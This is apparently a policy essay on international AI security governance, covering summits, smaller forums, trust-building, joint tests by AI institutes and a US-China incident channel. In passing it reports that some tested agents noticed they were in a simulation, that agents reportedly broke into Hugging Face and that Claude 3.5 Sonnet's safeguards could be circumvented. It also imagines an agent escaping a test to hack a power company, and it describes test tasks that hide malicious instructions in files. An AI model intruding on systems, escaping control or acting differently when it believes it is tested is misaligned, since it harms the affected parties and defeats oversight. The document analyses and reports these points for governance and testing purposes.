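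The difficulty of sharing sensitive details at a large summit is the critics' strongest point, since no change to the agenda or voting rules would solve it. But it applies to fewer tasks than they sometimes suggest. A summit could agree on a definition of an AI incident, a deadline for reporting one and a list of the offices that receive reports, because all of these can be public. Governments could send the sensitive details through a smaller channel.

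### Agendas, publicity and changing hosts

A summit's agenda tends to grow because new participants bring new concerns, and the host needs to offer each of them a reason to come. Koremenos and colleagues expect institutions to take on more issues as their membership grows and becomes more varied. They also note that a broader agenda gives governments more to negotiate, lets any of them hold up the whole agreement to get more of what it wants, and means a failure on one issue can spread to the rest.

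According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, many people guessed that the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement partly because of its language about diversity and inclusion. If so, a dispute that had little to do with dangerous models made it harder for countries to agree on anything about them.

A wider agenda also changes who needs to take part. Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits take on general problems such as misinformation, the relevant companies will be a much larger part of the technology industry than a handful of advanced developers. The talks could then get caught up in old arguments about social media. They credit part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to its clear scope.

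Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung writes in Tech Policy Press that people who use the term "AI safety" for different risks may misunderstand one another and become less willing to cooperate. He proposes dividing a large conference into working groups on separate risks, each with a mix of governments, companies and researchers. A host could do this without inviting fewer countries.

A summit is expensive, and its host wants to announce a success on the last day, which affects what it asks for. Signatures and investments are easy to count, while a rule on handling classified test results would attract little attention even if it were the summit's most useful result. In New Delhi, Chatham House reported posters of Prime Minister Narendra Modi every few hundred metres and described the summit as a way to drum up business and show off Indian technology. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people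 at the conference and its trade fair.

Visiting leaders also speak to audiences at home. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," Vance told the Paris summit. A leader who has said this in front of cameras will find it harder to concede anything on safety the same afternoon. Officials meeting in private can explore a compromise and drop it without embarrassment. But a small meeting has the same problem if a president announces the results, as Macron did in November 2026.

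Promises are easily dropped when the host changes with each summit. The host's officials write the agenda, negotiate the text and then return to other work. The next government has its own priorities and may not have wanted the promises it inherits. For example, countries planned risk thresholds in Seoul, but France renamed the next summit the AI Action Summit and focused it on innovation and economic opportunities, and no permanent staff had the job of finishing the thresholds.

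Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues foresaw part of this problem: the first hosts knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI, but later hosts might not. Koremenos and colleagues would expect larger groups to have a greater need for a central staff, because they have more to coordinate. Yet the summits grew much larger without acquiring a secretariat.

Velasco and colleagues suggest ways to improve summits without changing who is invited. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, with a small core staff that stays on from one summit to the next. Countries would choose each host two years ahead, and officials would meet between summits to check whether governments and companies had kept their promises. These changes would give hosts less freedom, but they would address most of the complaint about continuity.

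### Must a broader agreement be shallower?

The critics' case depends on the assumption that the more states an agreement covers (its breadth), the less it requires of them (its depth). Political scientists have debated this assumption for decades.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued for starting with a small group. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with an example of eleven states that pollute the same body of water. He ranks the states by how much pollution they want to allow, and has the members vote on one limit for everybody. If all eleven join, a majority will settle on the limit preferred by the middle state, the sixth. If only the five strictest join, they will settle on the third state's preferred limit, which is much lower. The group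 can admit the other states later, once they are willing to accept that limit.

This example does not prove that the small group is better. Its five members pollute less, but the other six have promised nothing. A strict AI security agreement among countries without leading developers would have the same weakness.

Gilligan objects mainly to the single limit for all members. Real agreements often set different obligations for different members, and when he allowed for this, the trade-off disappeared. In his model, one state proposes a separate limit for each member, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. In his numerical example, four states would each choose to emit 1 unit of pollution, and a fifth, the least willing to cooperate, would emit 2. He compares a treaty among all five with one that leaves out the fifth.

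| Pollution by | No treaty | Treaty among four states | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of three other willing states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The least willing state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| All five states together | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the fifth and least willing state leads three of the others to cut their pollution further, to 0.11 instead of 0.33. They benefit when the fifth state reduces its pollution, so the proposer can ask more of them in return and still leave them better off than without a treaty. The fifth state gets an easier limit than the rest. The proposer also keeps part of the gain for itself, polluting slightly more than in the treaty among four (0.51 instead of 0.47), but the other states' extra cuts are far larger.

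The calculation about consensus changes similarly if obligations can differ. If each state did as much as it was willing to, the average would be 0.5 in a group of any size. The combined effort of 91 states would be about 45, compared with just under 1 if all of them had to accept the level of the least willing. The estimate of 45 is too optimistic, because states rarely offer the most they would accept, but the comparison shows how much of the loss comes from requiring every state to do the same thing.

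Gilligan acknowledges an important limitation of his result. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, enjoying cleaner water without cutting its own pollution. It joins only because its refusal would block the treaty for everyone. In practice, treaties usually take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them, so a reluctant state can let the others go ahead. A country with a leading AI developer could do the same, and benefit from its rivals' caution while its own company carried on.

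For some AI security tasks, it would make sense for countries to have different duties. A country with a leading developer could accept outside audits of that company. A country with large data centres could report who uses them for very large training runs, and a country with neither could promise to report incidents. One country's lighter duty would not weaken another's, so there would be little reason to keep willing countries out.

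Gilligan expects the trade-off to return for tasks that need one rule for everyone. His example is European monetary union, where members share a single money supply and strict entry conditions kept some countries out. Members of an AI forum would need a common definition of an incident, or they would not know what to report. They would also need a common rule on confidentiality, because one careless member could expose a secret shared with all of them. The case for a small group is therefore much stronger for sharing secrets than for auditing companies.

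Koremenos and colleagues expect states to restrict membership when members are tempted to cheat or cannot tell who is sincere, because demanding entry conditions discourage those who do not intend to comply. They expect states to widen it when the main dispute is over who gains, because more members make more trades possible. Both are conjectures for researchers to test.

In AI security, a developer could gain a great deal by ignoring a limit that its rivals obey, and countries disagree about who should have access to the technology. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that membership rules cannot solve both problems at once. They suggest that countries could keep the group small enough to deal with cheating and negotiate over a wider range of issues to settle the dispute over gains. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wants a smaller group, but with a narrower agenda, which would leave its members with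 less to trade.

A group that starts with deep cooperation can also lose that depth as it grows. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* explores this possibility for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization. The worry is that because members decide by consensus, each new one makes the next agreement harder to reach. But Gilligan points out that European cooperation deepened while the European Union expanded, and suggests that more flexible rules may have helped.

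The record of earlier AI bodies also suggests that a small membership is not enough. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, agree that broad bodies produce vague principles. All members of the G20 support fairness in AI, for example, but in the EU that principle led to bans on facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, allows technology that recognises people's ethnicity. But they also found that the smaller Global Partnership on AI, which 15 countries founded in 2020, had made little progress towards meaningful governance. Members of the G7 disagreed about what kind of international rules to write, although all of them are rich democracies.

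Roberts and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to competition. Governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, so they are reluctant to accept limits and suspicious of one another's motives. A smaller forum may help them manage this rivalry if they meet often enough to learn who keeps promises, but its size would not remove the rivalry or give them a reason to start meeting.

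### What large summits add

Defenders of the summits can point to three advantages that a quiet committee would struggle to match. The easiest to demonstrate is the deadline. Velasco and colleagues, writing before the Paris summit, argued that regular meetings had turned early discussions into firm commitments. The best example is the companies' safety frameworks, which developers promised at one summit and were due to deliver by the next. A standing forum could also set deadlines, but a company that missed one would attract less attention.

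A prime minister who has to speak about AI in front of other leaders at a summit will ask officials to prepare, and decisions that have waited for months may get made. Velasco and colleagues also report that the summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies, presumably because executives wanted something to announce. This is plausible but hard to check from outside, and the memo drew on a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits. Leaders' attention can also do harm if a leader comes to oppose safety rules, as happened in Paris.

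The third advantage is issue linkage, which means combining two subjects so that each side gets something it wants. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Koremenos and colleagues argue that such a trade can make agreement possible when states could not agree on either subject alone. It can also help with enforcement, because a state that breaks its word on one subject may lose benefits on another.

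Countries could make such a trade over AI. Many want computing power, training and access to advanced models, and the countries that have them want other governments to report incidents and protect model weights. A meeting devoted entirely to security would have less to offer the countries that lack these resources. This is a serious objection to the critics' demand for narrow agendas, since the topics that distract a summit from security could also give countries a reason to agree on it.

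The New Delhi signatories endorsed both wider access to AI and secure systems without linking them. No government had to accept a security duty to receive anything. A deal that exchanged access for security commitments would have to specify who provides the computing power, who reports incidents and what happens if either side stops. Ministers are unlikely to settle those terms at a summit that lasts a few days. Officials would have to negotiate most of them beforehand in a smaller group, which is close to what Chatham House recommends, with the summit as their deadline.

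## What makes a smaller forum trusted, and do the existing ones work?

A small forum has fewer governments that could leak a secret, but being small doesn't give members a reason to share one. They are more likely to share if they meet often, agree on who may pass information on, get something in return and can punish a member that cheats. Existing AI bodies have only some of these features. The network of AI security institutes meets about twice a year and has agreed on some test methods, but its joint tests have required members to share few secrets. The most sensitive testing depends on American developers, and news broke in September 2026 that the US government had asked two of these developers to withhold new models from Britain until it had reviewed them.

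### Where trust comes from

A government that trusts another expects it to keep secrets and return favours even when it could gain by doing otherwise. This trust most often comes from repeated dealings. Officials who will need a partner's help next month have a reason to treat that partner fairly now, and each meeting gives them more evidence of how the partner behaves.

It also helps if the staff know each other. An engineer who has worked with a counterpart abroad can call them to ask whether an alarming test result is real before either government sends a formal warning. These relationships take years to build and often end when people change jobs, which is one reason to give a forum permanent staff.

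In reciprocal disclosure, each side tells the other something it would rather keep from outsiders, so both have something to lose if the arrangement breaks down. If one side cheats, the others usually punish it by no longer sharing with it. This penalty needs no court or treaty, but it works only if the cheat still wants what the others have.

AI institutes also need the trust of companies, which may not belong to the forum. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) warns that if the British or American institute handles trade secrets carelessly, developers may stop disclosing anything the law doesn't force them to. An institute may therefore have to refuse a partner government's request for information even if it trusts that government.

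Thurnherr provisionally sorts information by the damage a leak could do. The two institutes could share definitions of an AI incident, evaluation standards and testing software with the whole network by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and test results for released models. They would not give the network test results for unreleased models, access to those models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading developers, or proprietary information such as model weights, although they might share these with particular allies. On this view, the network could define an incident but would be the wrong place to report a serious one in detail.

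Rules for passing on information can be simple. Cybersecurity teams around the world use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender puts one of four labels on a message. FIRST, an association of teams that respond to computer incidents, maintains the current version.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people in a meeting |
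| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know (a stricter version excludes the clients) |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

If the British institute found that a model could break into banking software, it could send a red message to one named officer at each partner institute while engineers fixed the flaw. Once they had a fix, the institute could change the label to amber so that each partner could warn the banks it advises, and later change it to clear. A recipient who wants to share the message more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender first.

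The protocol has no legal force, cannot reveal who broke the rule, and doesn't oblige anybody to send a message. But it lets a government share a finding and keep some say over where it goes next.

### How often should members meet?

The prisoner's dilemma helps explain why regular meetings can sustain cooperation. Suppose two governments meet to exchange findings about dangerous models. If both share, each gains 3. If neither shares, each gains 1. If only one shares, the sharer gains 0 and the other gains 5. If they meet only once, each government does better by withholding, because it gains 5 instead of 3 if the other shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other withholds. Both therefore withhold and gain 1 each, although they could have gained 3 each by sharing.

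Now suppose they keep meeting, and each government shares until the other cheats, then stops sharing for good. Let w be the weight a government puts on the next meeting compared with the present one. If w is 0.4, a gain at the next meeting is worth 40 percent as much as the same gain today. The weight is low if a government is impatient or doubts that the forum will last.

A government that always shares gets 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). One that cheats gets 5 now and 1 at every later meeting, or 5 + w/(1 − w) in total. Sharing is at least as good as cheating if

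3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A government that puts a weight of 0.4 on next year won't cooperate if meetings are yearly, because that weight is too low. The same government puts a weight of about 0.93 on next month, since 0.93 to the power of 12 is roughly 0.4, so it will cooperate if meetings are monthly.

| Meetings | Weight on the next meeting | Total from sharing | Total from cheating | Does cooperation hold? |
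|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.40 | 5.0 | 5.7 | No |
| Twice a year | 0.63 | 8.2 | 6.7 | Yes |
| Monthly | 0.93 | 40.8 | 17.6 | Yes |

The totals grow with more frequent meetings because each meeting offers the same gains. If the gains at a monthly meeting were one-twelfth as large, both totals would shrink by the same factor and the comparison would not change. In this example, cooperation holds if meetings are at most about nine months apart.

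The calculation assumes that each government detects cheating before the next meeting. If detection takes a year, monthly meetings are no better than yearly ones, because the cheat gains 5 at each of twelve meetings before the penalty begins. This is a serious problem for AI security, because withholding information leaves little trace. If an institute finds a dangerous capability and tells nobody, its partners may learn of it only when criminals find it too. Joint tests partly solve this, because institutes that test the same model can see whether a partner's results are missing or implausible.

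Permanent retaliation is also harsher than most governments would want, since a single misunderstanding could end the forum. With monthly meetings, a milder penalty would be enough. If the other members withheld from the cheat at the next two meetings, it would lose more than it had gained.

A larger temptation to cheat also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If one exceptional secret made cheating worth 40 instead of 5, the required weight would rise to about 0.95, and even monthly meetings would fall short. A forum that handles routine findings well may therefore fail when it has to handle the most important one.

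### The network of institutes

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met again in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026, and planned another meeting at the New Delhi summit. The gaps between meetings are short enough for cooperation to hold in the example above, although real governments may be less patient than those in the example.

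The network has very little power. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its priorities, and qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It sets up no common budget or secretariat, and no member can demand information from another or from a developer. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million around the launch, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, but the money was for research on AI-generated content, not for running the network. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* discussed a secretariat and a tiered structure. So far the members have relied on one government at a time to organise their work, first the United States as chair and then the United Kingdom as coordinator.

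In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a greater focus on the science of testing. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of the American institute. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), that institute takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The narrower purpose has probably helped keep the United States in the network, because countries can agree on how to measure a model without committing to restrict it.

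The members have since agreed on some basic principles. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, make their tests repeatable, report how uncertain the results are and consider different languages. The members did not agree on what information to share, which the UK institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as an open question. The UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a later proposal from Canada's institute to publish as much as possible about methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

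The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. These tests bear most directly on AI security. The network's members plan to cover agents next, but for now an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will attack another company's computers needs other guidance.

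### The joint tests

The members have published three joint tests. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results considerably.

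The second test, in February 2025, checked whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third test, in July 2025, was the largest and tested agents. Singapore's institute led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or a password among tweets the agent had to post. The tools were simulated, so the agents could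 not do real damage.

The members gave these tasks to two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models judged the results, and human reviewers labelled each result independently. The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. In the previous test, which used conversations instead of agents, the best results for some categories were about 99 percent. The judge models disagreed with the human reviewers in about a quarter of cases, usually because the models were more lenient.

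The low pass rates only partly reflect dangerous behaviour. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use its tools properly, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. Each result comes from a single run. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more likely to do harm.

The British institute led the other part, on cyberattacks. Institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open-source models on public hacking exercises and varied the settings to see how the results changed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that letting the models work for twice as long produced almost no extra successes. But faults in the simulated computers affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed, so the test may have understated their abilities.

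The members mainly wanted to improve their methods, which is useful groundwork because a warning from another country's institute is hard to act on if nobody knows how it ran the test. But the work required little trust. Most tasks came from public benchmarks and several models were open-weight, so an institute could take part without revealing much it wanted to keep secret.

The members also played unequal parts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role and found that those leading a test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, reviewed and labelled results in an earlier test and wrote new fraud tasks for the third, but the paper found no record of it running a model. A country in this position gains experience and credit, but it still depends on others to find out whether a model is dangerous and has less to offer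 in exchange for secrets.

The most important absence was that of the United States, the only member missing from the participant lists in Seah and colleagues' report and in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the second test. Any future exchange of findings about unreleased models would depend heavily on the country whose companies build most of them.

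More sensitive work has taken place between pairs of members. In November 2024 the American and British institutes reported on their pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that its safeguards against harmful requests could be "routinely circumvented", according to TIME. Singapore and South Korea also followed up the third joint test as a pair, studying agents that expose private data by accident during ordinary work (Singapore AISI, 2026).

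### The G7

The G7 has worked together for longer than any AI body, and its members are close allies. But its leaders meet only once a year, and it has no permanent secretariat or laboratory. Its officials meet more often, which helps, but the G7 would still depend on national institutes for any finding about a dangerous model.

Technology executives joined the leaders at their June 2026 summit in Évian. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) objects to the image of politicians and executives at one table while the rest of the world looked on. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that governments should build on open science instead. She praises the network of institutes as one of the most tangible results of the AI summits.

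Having executives present also helps security, because only the developers can shut down or withhold a closed model. But close relations among the leaders did not guarantee access to American technology. That same month, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and three months later the press reported that it had also restricted the British institute's access.

### How Britain lost early access and got it back

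Britain's well-funded AI Security Institute tests models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers, the most important of which are American.

The US restrictions began with the public release of models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had withdrawn access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a rare directive from the Commerce Department. The government restored access only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. From then on, developers needed the government's approval for their lists of early-access partners, although a White House official insisted that companies took part voluntarily. OpenAI also agreed to a limited release of its next model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company did not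 want this arrangement in the long term.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations. It was the first time the company had left the British institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He added that the institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

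Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them (relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and had the same policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

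This was a request, not a legal ban, but the companies had good reason to comply. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report, describes a choice between withholding models from the institute and displeasing the White House. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible.

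The news was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was then at the UN General Assembly in New York, promoting the institute for a leading role in AI safety and calling for a single set of global principles. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

The US government reversed its position less than three weeks later. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release,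 Reversing Trump Policy*, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

It is unclear how much testing Britain missed. De Zoete's letter mentions only Mythos 5.1, and The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The practical damage may have been small, but the institute learned that a foreign government could interrupt its main source of information at any time.

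### Trust that rests on one government's permission

The request came even though Britain had most of what a trusted partner needs. It is a close American ally, and its institute had skilled staff, plenty of money and two years of joint work with its American counterpart.

The American reasoning had some merit. A government that gets a powerful hacking model first can use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems before others have it, and every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. This is the usual argument for a small forum, taken so far that only one member is left. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so if the model leaks or a rival developer builds one like it, the delay in sharing it leaves an ally less prepared.

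The US government had apparently not promised to let Britain test American models early, so Britain could not accuse it of breaking its word. Britain also had little to retaliate with. It could have stopped sharing its test results, but the American institute can test the same models itself.

In the repeated game, a partner that hardly needs the cooperation has little reason to resist a temptation to end it. Suppose the stronger side would still gain 2.9 at each meeting after cooperation broke down, instead of 1. The weight it must put on the next meeting to keep cooperating would rise from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9), or about 0.95, and even monthly meetings would not be enough.

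If Narayan's account is right, the reversal suggests that personal relationships can restore access. But American policy may have been changing anyway. In the same few days, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. When a country relies on someone else's technology, he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

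Most other members of the network have smaller institutes and less influence in Washington. Gizmodo reported in June 2026 that the American institute's ability to publish its findings was in doubt, so these members might not learn much from it either. Even if the other nine members trusted one another, they would have few findings to share about unreleased American models unless the US government allowed it.

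Written terms would reduce this dependence. The US government could keep the right to test first but promise to finish within 30 days. Named partner institutes would then get access unless the government explained why not. The US would lose little security, because it would still have time to protect its own systems. Britain could tell a delay from a refusal, and could show if the US had broken its promise.

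Governments could also rely on their own laws. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, whether or not the developer agrees. But the act covers only models that developers offer in the European Union, so it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1 in September, when Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations.

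## Can the forum work without both the United States and China?

A forum of American allies could be useful without China, because its members could exchange test results they would never show Beijing. But it could not stop the United States and China from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, or persuade either of them to hold back a dangerous model the other might build first. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By mid-November they had not explained publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a message. Cold War experience suggests that rivals can make such a channel work without trusting each other, as long as it requires little of them.

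Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide within hours whether somebody ordered it. Washington needs to convince China of its explanation, not just allies such as Britain and Japan. A forum that chooses its members by how much they already trust one another will leave out either the United States or China.

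### Three possible memberships

A forum of allies could share the most information, because their intelligence services already exchange secrets and their AI institutes have tested models together. Allies could also promise the most, because each could pass similar laws for its own developers and let auditors check compliance. But their rules would not bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models people use worldwide. American developers would also argue that strict limits help China catch up. An allied forum would still depend on Washington's permission, as Britain learned when it lost early access to American models.

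The United States and China could share much less if they met alone. Neither would show the other how to get around its best model's safeguards. They could warn each other about incidents, compare general testing methods, and promise to keep humans in charge of certain decisions. Since neither is likely to admit the other's inspectors to its laboratories, each could check little beyond what happened on its own networks. The advantage of this format is that only two governments have to agree, and most leading developers answer to one of them.

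A small mixed group would include the United States, China and a few other countries, such as Britain, India and Singapore. Members would have to assume that anything they told the group would reach both Washington and Beijing, so it would be a poor place to share secrets. But the group could write common definitions and deadlines. The other countries could also supply inspectors or testers whom both powers might accept, which neither power can do itself.

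| Members | Could share | Could promise | Could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies only | Detailed test results, including some on unreleased models if Washington agrees | Similar legal duties for their own developers | A good deal, through audits under national law |
| The United States and China | Warnings and general testing methods | To report incidents that may affect the other | Little beyond what each sees on its own networks |
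| Small mixed group | Only what both powers may see | Common definitions and deadlines | Some promises, if both powers accept outside testers |

Allies could start alone and invite China later, once their rules worked. Downs and colleagues recommend this sequence for treaties in general, and it would let the allies settle technical questions with partners they know. The risk is that China would have little reason to accept rules it had no part in writing, and might by then have persuaded other countries to adopt its own.

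### What the two governments want

The Trump administration objects to letting international bodies decide what American developers may do. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected attempts by such bodies to control AI centrally. Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

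The administration has nevertheless signed the New Delhi declaration, stayed in the network of AI security institutes and agreed to a channel with China. These decisions are consistent with its objection, because none of them gives an outside body any power over an American company.

Trump's description of the Chinese position has been less consistent. Before Xi visited Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). After the visit, he told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan. He added that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. If he believes that Chinese safety proposals are meant to slow America down, his officials will find it hard to persuade him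 to accept any agreement that burdens American developers.

In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. He was answering a reporter who asked whether dialogue with Washington would be enough, and he called that dialogue an important pathway. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative objects to countries forming exclusive groups that hold back others' AI development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai.

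This position serves China's interests as well as its principles. China does not belong to the network of institutes, so it has a reason to prefer venues where it has a seat. It holds a veto in the Security Council, and many developing countries share its complaints about access to technology. Yet it has also been willing to join narrower talks, including the Bletchley Park summit, to which it was invited, and a dialogue with only two members.

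The United States and China can both accept a bilateral channel because it creates neither an international regulator, which Washington would reject, nor a club of American allies, which Beijing would resent. That may explain why they agreed on it before anything more demanding.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

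The September 2026 agreement came out of trade talks. China's Ministry of Commerce said negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, Global Times reported in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They placed the AI dialogue within their economic consultations, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who then held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI.

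After Xi's visit, the White House announced that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and that the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents. China confirmed the dialogue and the channel. The two governments use different names for the technology, but this is probably harmless. The White House called it "super intelligence" in its announcement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China kept the term "artificial intelligence", and its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

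Trade officials can reach their leaders quickly, and the two teams already know each other. But the arrangement exposes the AI talks to quarrels over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested discussing how to respond to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

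Much about the channel is still undefined. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in September that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a message, or what each side would disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by 17 November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

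Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about the threshold for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and each would reveal something about a company's failures. Chan's would be easier to accept, but the other country would already know something was wrong by the time a hospital had shut down.

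Triolo also said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff for the channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons. A government may not know whether an incident was an accident or an attack when the first message arrives, so the channel would need to accept reports that don't state a cause.

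Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC meeting. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The word "major" leaves room for autonomous weapons in smaller operations, and each side could decide for itself which actions count as major. In Xinhua's more general account, Xi called for cooperation against security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

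It is unclear whether this meeting was the exchange due by November. The Korea Times had expected the promise to refer to the leaders' meeting, and the leaders did discuss AI. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session led by He and Bessent. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. On a generous reading, the two sides kept their promise to talk, but they had not yet created a working channel.

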